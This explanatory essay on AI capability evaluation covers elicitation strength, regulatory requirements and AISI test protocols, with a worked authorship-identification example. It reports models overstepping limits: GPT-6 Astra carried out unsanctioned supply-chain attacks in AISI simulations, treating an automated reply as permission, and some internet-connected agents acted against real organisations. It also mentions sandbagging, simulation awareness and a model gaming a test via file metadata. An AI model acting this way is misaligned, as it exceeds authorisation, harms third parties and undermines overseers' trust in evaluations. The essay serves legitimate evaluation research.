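Memorized text can also make a test score misleading, as with the causal-reasoning dataset that GPT-4 had largely memorized. A tester could check for this by extraction, giving the model the first half of a competition problem and seeing whether it completes the rest exactly. A model that does so may still have the skill, but the tester would need a new problem to find out. Failing to complete the text wouldn't rule out memorization, since the model may have stored the solution without the exact wording of the question.

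## Which decisions need prompted tests and which need unprompted ones?

A court deciding whether a model holds a copy of a newspaper article may care only whether the model has stored the text, even if it produces that text just once in 20,000 attempts. A publisher worried about losing readers needs to know how often people would receive the text. Evaluators have to fit the test to the decision, much as courts require different mental abilities depending on what a person is doing.

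Suppose a company is about to release a model that may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous post by comparing it with samples of people's writing. Three of the company's decisions depend on this ability.

| Decision | What the company needs to know | Suitable test | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to add safeguards against stalkers | What a determined user could obtain | Strong elicitation, with tools, a large token budget and repeated attempts | The best score and the effort behind it |
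| Whether to advertise the feature | What ordinary users will get | Prompts like those that users write | The average score on one attempt |
| Whether to let the model summarize staff complaints | What the model will do unasked | Complaints to summarize, with no request for a name | How often it names someone anyway |

A low score with ordinary prompts doesn't show that someone hiding from a stalker is safe, because the stalker can keep trying new prompts. A high score after weeks of tuning is no reason for a customer to buy the feature. A model that names authors well when asked may or may not name them when it writes a summary.

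### What a determined user could obtain

In December 2026, AISI published a test of this kind that used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI switched off the models' safeguards, told them to take control of part of the network, and gave them no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens.

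Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that it can do the task reliably under these conditions.

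The test differed from real conditions because nobody was defending the simulated network and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. AISI stressed that the test showed the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both statements can be true, because the test may underestimate what the models could do with better tools and still overestimate what an attacker would achieve against a company with a good security team.

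### What official texts require

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, covers models that pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimize the risk that a model scores too low because of poor elicitation or sandbagging. Their elicitation must be at least as good as that of people who might misuse the model, and it must match how the developer expects people to use the model, for example by including the same tools.

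The Code also says that testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Even when testers use the expected tools, their results may not show what ordinary users get, because testers may write much better prompts. The Code's definition of elicitation causes a different problem because it covers work to "systematically enhance" a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. An evaluator who strengthens a tendency before measuring it learns how strong it can become, not how often it appears in normal use. For example, a model that resists being shut down after a prompt tells it to protect itself at all costs may only be following the prompt.

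Developers don't have to sign the Code. They can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with what eight AI companies reported. The measures it lists include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 suits this purpose only if the person misusing the model could recognize a good answer among the five.

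The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, specify some of the conditions under which a model must show a capability. *Path to Astra* describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. Or, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and expert assessments.

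If an expert guided the model through each step, its success wouldn't meet either condition. The model may use tools, since OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model has this ability "with the right tools and access". A model could therefore fall below the Critical level and still be very useful to a criminal who can guide it.

One misuse threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns well-funded teams that want to develop new ones. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including the results of its capability and alignment evaluations. However, the policy's main sections don't prescribe an elicitation method, and Anthropic writes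 that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

For the risk that a model sabotages its users, the policy suggests evidence that the model can't do so unnoticed and evidence that it isn't inclined to try. The first requires strong elicitation, and the second requires tasks in which nobody asks for sabotage.

A developer can miss simple elicitation methods. In the change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially underestimated capabilities. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. Weak elicitation matters most when a low score is enough to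 permit a release. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

AISI has a more practical guide, a checklist that its researchers use for elicitation experiments. AISI covers four main tasks:

1. Establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study.
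2. Fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help.
3. Prevent data leakage, and check whether the test tasks differ from those used to develop the elicitation.
4. Report positive and negative results in a consistent format.

The baseline shows how much the elicitation added. If a model scores 52 per cent with a new harness, the harness may have made a large difference or almost none, depending on whether the model scored 18 or 50 per cent without it.

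Data leakage happens when information about the test tasks reaches the model or the people who tune its prompts. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task whatever the prompt. The scores will still vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will be about 42 per cent on average. A tester who reports that score will overstate the model's success rate by about 12 points. Retesting the best prompt on new tasks would bring the expected score back to 30 per cent.

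AISI reports negative results so that its researchers don't repeat each other's work. These results also help readers of an evaluation see that the tester tried 20 prompts rather than just one.

AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in their technical skill at elicitation, their access to computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which helps them write prompts and judge answers. The table applies these differences to the model that identifies anonymous authors.

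| Attacker | Skills and resources | Elicitation that represents the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A former partner | No technical skill, a few evenings | A public chatbot, simple prompts and a few dozen attempts |
| A private investigator | Experience in checking identities, a few thousand dollars | Better instructions, text-comparison tools and a large token budget |
| A state security agency | Engineers, linguists and a data centre | A custom harness and fine-tuning on thousands of authors |

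If the model fails with the investigator's methods, the company has some evidence that investigators can't use it for this purpose, but much less evidence that the state agency can't.

### What ordinary users will get

To measure what ordinary users get, an evaluator should leave the safeguards on, use the product's normal settings and write prompts the way users do. AISI's RealityTest, for example, measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It is based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. Another AISI study found that a user's phrasing affects a model's sycophancy, or how readily it flatters or agrees with the user. A tester who repeats one carefully written question 1,000 times would miss such effects.

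The company with the authorship feature could ask 100 customers to write their own prompts. It should count all the answers, including those to customers who forgot to supply writing samples. Failures caused by missing samples are weak evidence of the model's ability, but paying customers would get them too.

### What a model does unasked

A model can have an ability and hardly ever use it unless someone asks. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) looked for what he calls non-causal solutions, where a problem goes away through something like divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. He gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of resources. Each model wrote a story and practical advice for each scenario five times, for a total of 300 responses.

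None of the 300 contained a non-causal solution. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate was 0 to 1.2 per cent. When Shigemura asked the three models directly for examples of such solutions, they supplied them in 25, 26 and 24 of 30 trials each, or 80–87 per cent.

He acknowledges several limits. He classified all the responses himself, and no one else checked them. He used the models through their websites, so other researchers can't be sure of testing the same versions. He added the direct requests afterwards as an informal check. He tested only two kinds of task and one definition of a non-causal solution.

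The direct requests also hinted heavily at the answer. One asked for examples "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model could succeed by repeating the prompt. This hardly matters here, since nobody doubts that these models have encountered miracles in fiction. A bigger problem is that Shigemura attributes the result to suppression without a comparison to show that anything was suppressed. Most people asked for a short story about an unexpected challenge might not end it with a miracle either. The study does show that a model's success on request can be a very poor guide to how often it does the same thing unasked.

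Even a low rate of harmful behaviour can matter. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release version of Astra that AISI tested completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

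The models attacked software outside the scope of the security test they were taking. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this activity. The simulation had no internet connection, and the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its thinking that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that AISI then made the instructions more explicit, limiting the test to a list of local systems. Astra still completed attacks occasionally, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

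The percentages measure capability as well as propensity, because a model has to be capable of an attack to complete one. Suppose two models each begin an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one finishes 97 per cent of its attacks and the other 21 per cent. They would complete attacks in about 29 and 6 per cent of runs, despite being equally inclined to try. A difference in capability probably isn't the whole explanation for Astra, since AISI also found that it engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate. Evaluators should still report attempts and completed attacks separately.

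AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limit on its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified its actions by saying that the attack wasn't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

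OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round, finding Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation Astra received 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks.

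Both results can be right, because a model's propensity to misbehave depends on the situation. AISI drew on earlier incidents to study a situation in which models were likely to misbehave, while OpenAI's simulation covered a broad range of work. Estimating how often Astra would attack in use requires knowing how often it encounters situations like AISI's. If one task in 10,000 were like that, and Astra behaved in those tasks as it did in AISI's test, it would complete about 29 attacks per million tasks.

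### The case against relying on maximum elicitation

Strong elicitation is expensive. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a smaller organization couldn't do this for every capability. But running a test often costs much less than building it. The median cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. Evaluators can also save their greatest efforts for capabilities that would be dangerous to miss.

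Critics can also object that few criminals have a team of specialists and weeks to spend on prompts. AISI responds by matching the effort put into prompting to the attacker's resources. Results that nobody outside a laboratory could obtain today may still be useful, because AISI believes that elicitation can help forecast what future models will do. The cost of an attack can also fall quickly. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429 per success in Zero Energy, more than twice that of its successor.

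A high elicited score may also give customers an inflated idea of how useful a model is. This is a good reason to report the score with ordinary prompts as well, but it doesn't make the elicited score wrong. Customers need the score with ordinary prompts and security agencies need the elicited score, so an evaluator who publishes only one will mislead whoever needs the other.

The hardest objection to answer is that a realistic test can itself do harm. In a comparison of two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Some agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less like a real attack.

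### A worked report

Here is how the company might report its test of whether the model can identify anonymous authors. All the figures are invented. Each task consists of an anonymous post and writing samples from 50 people, one of whom wrote it. Volunteers wrote the posts for the test, so the posts can't have been in the model's training data. The evaluators play the part of a private investigator.

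| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected score from guessing | 2% |
| Unaided score, one attempt | 36 of 200 posts (18%) |
| Best elicited score, one attempt | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Elicitation used | Better instructions, a text-comparison tool and 5 million tokens per post |
| Effort spent | Two engineers for 20 working days, who tried 12 prompts and three harnesses on 100 other posts |
| Ten attempts, best answer chosen with the answer key | 156 of 200 (78%) |
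| Ten attempts, most common answer | 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Control with the writing samples shuffled among the names | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
| Elicited score when told the author's city, which leaves five candidates | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Same cue, but without the post | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Customers' own prompts, one attempt | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Author named unasked in a summary | 4 of 500 summaries (0.8%) |

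The evaluators also read the transcript of every success. They had first counted 107 successes with the best elicitation, but in three of them the model had found the author's name in a file's properties. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for the same reason, to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its scores.

When the samples were shuffled so that the names no longer matched them, the model's score fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that it had been comparing writing styles. The city is a strong cue, since random guessing among five people would be right 20 per cent of the time. The company therefore shouldn't use 69 per cent as its main result. But an investigator may already know which city the author lives in. The cued score is realistic for that case, and the report should compare it with the 21 per cent.

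An investigator who makes ten attempts has no answer key, so the relevant score is 54 per cent and not 78.

The evidence supports the claim that the model can identify the author of an anonymous post about half the time (95 per cent confidence interval 45 to 59 per cent) if it has a text-comparison tool, 5 million tokens per post, and writing by 50 people, one of whom is the author. A more skilled team might do better. The test doesn't show what the model would do if the real author weren't among the 50, and it might well name someone else.

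On these results, the company should add safeguards before release, because a stalker could benefit from being right half the time. It shouldn't sell the feature to employers, who would get the wrong name for 78 per cent of posts if they wrote prompts like those of the customers in the test. It should also be wary of letting the model summarize anonymous complaints. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, if the model summarized 10,000 complaints a year, it would name a suspected author in about 80 of them without being asked.
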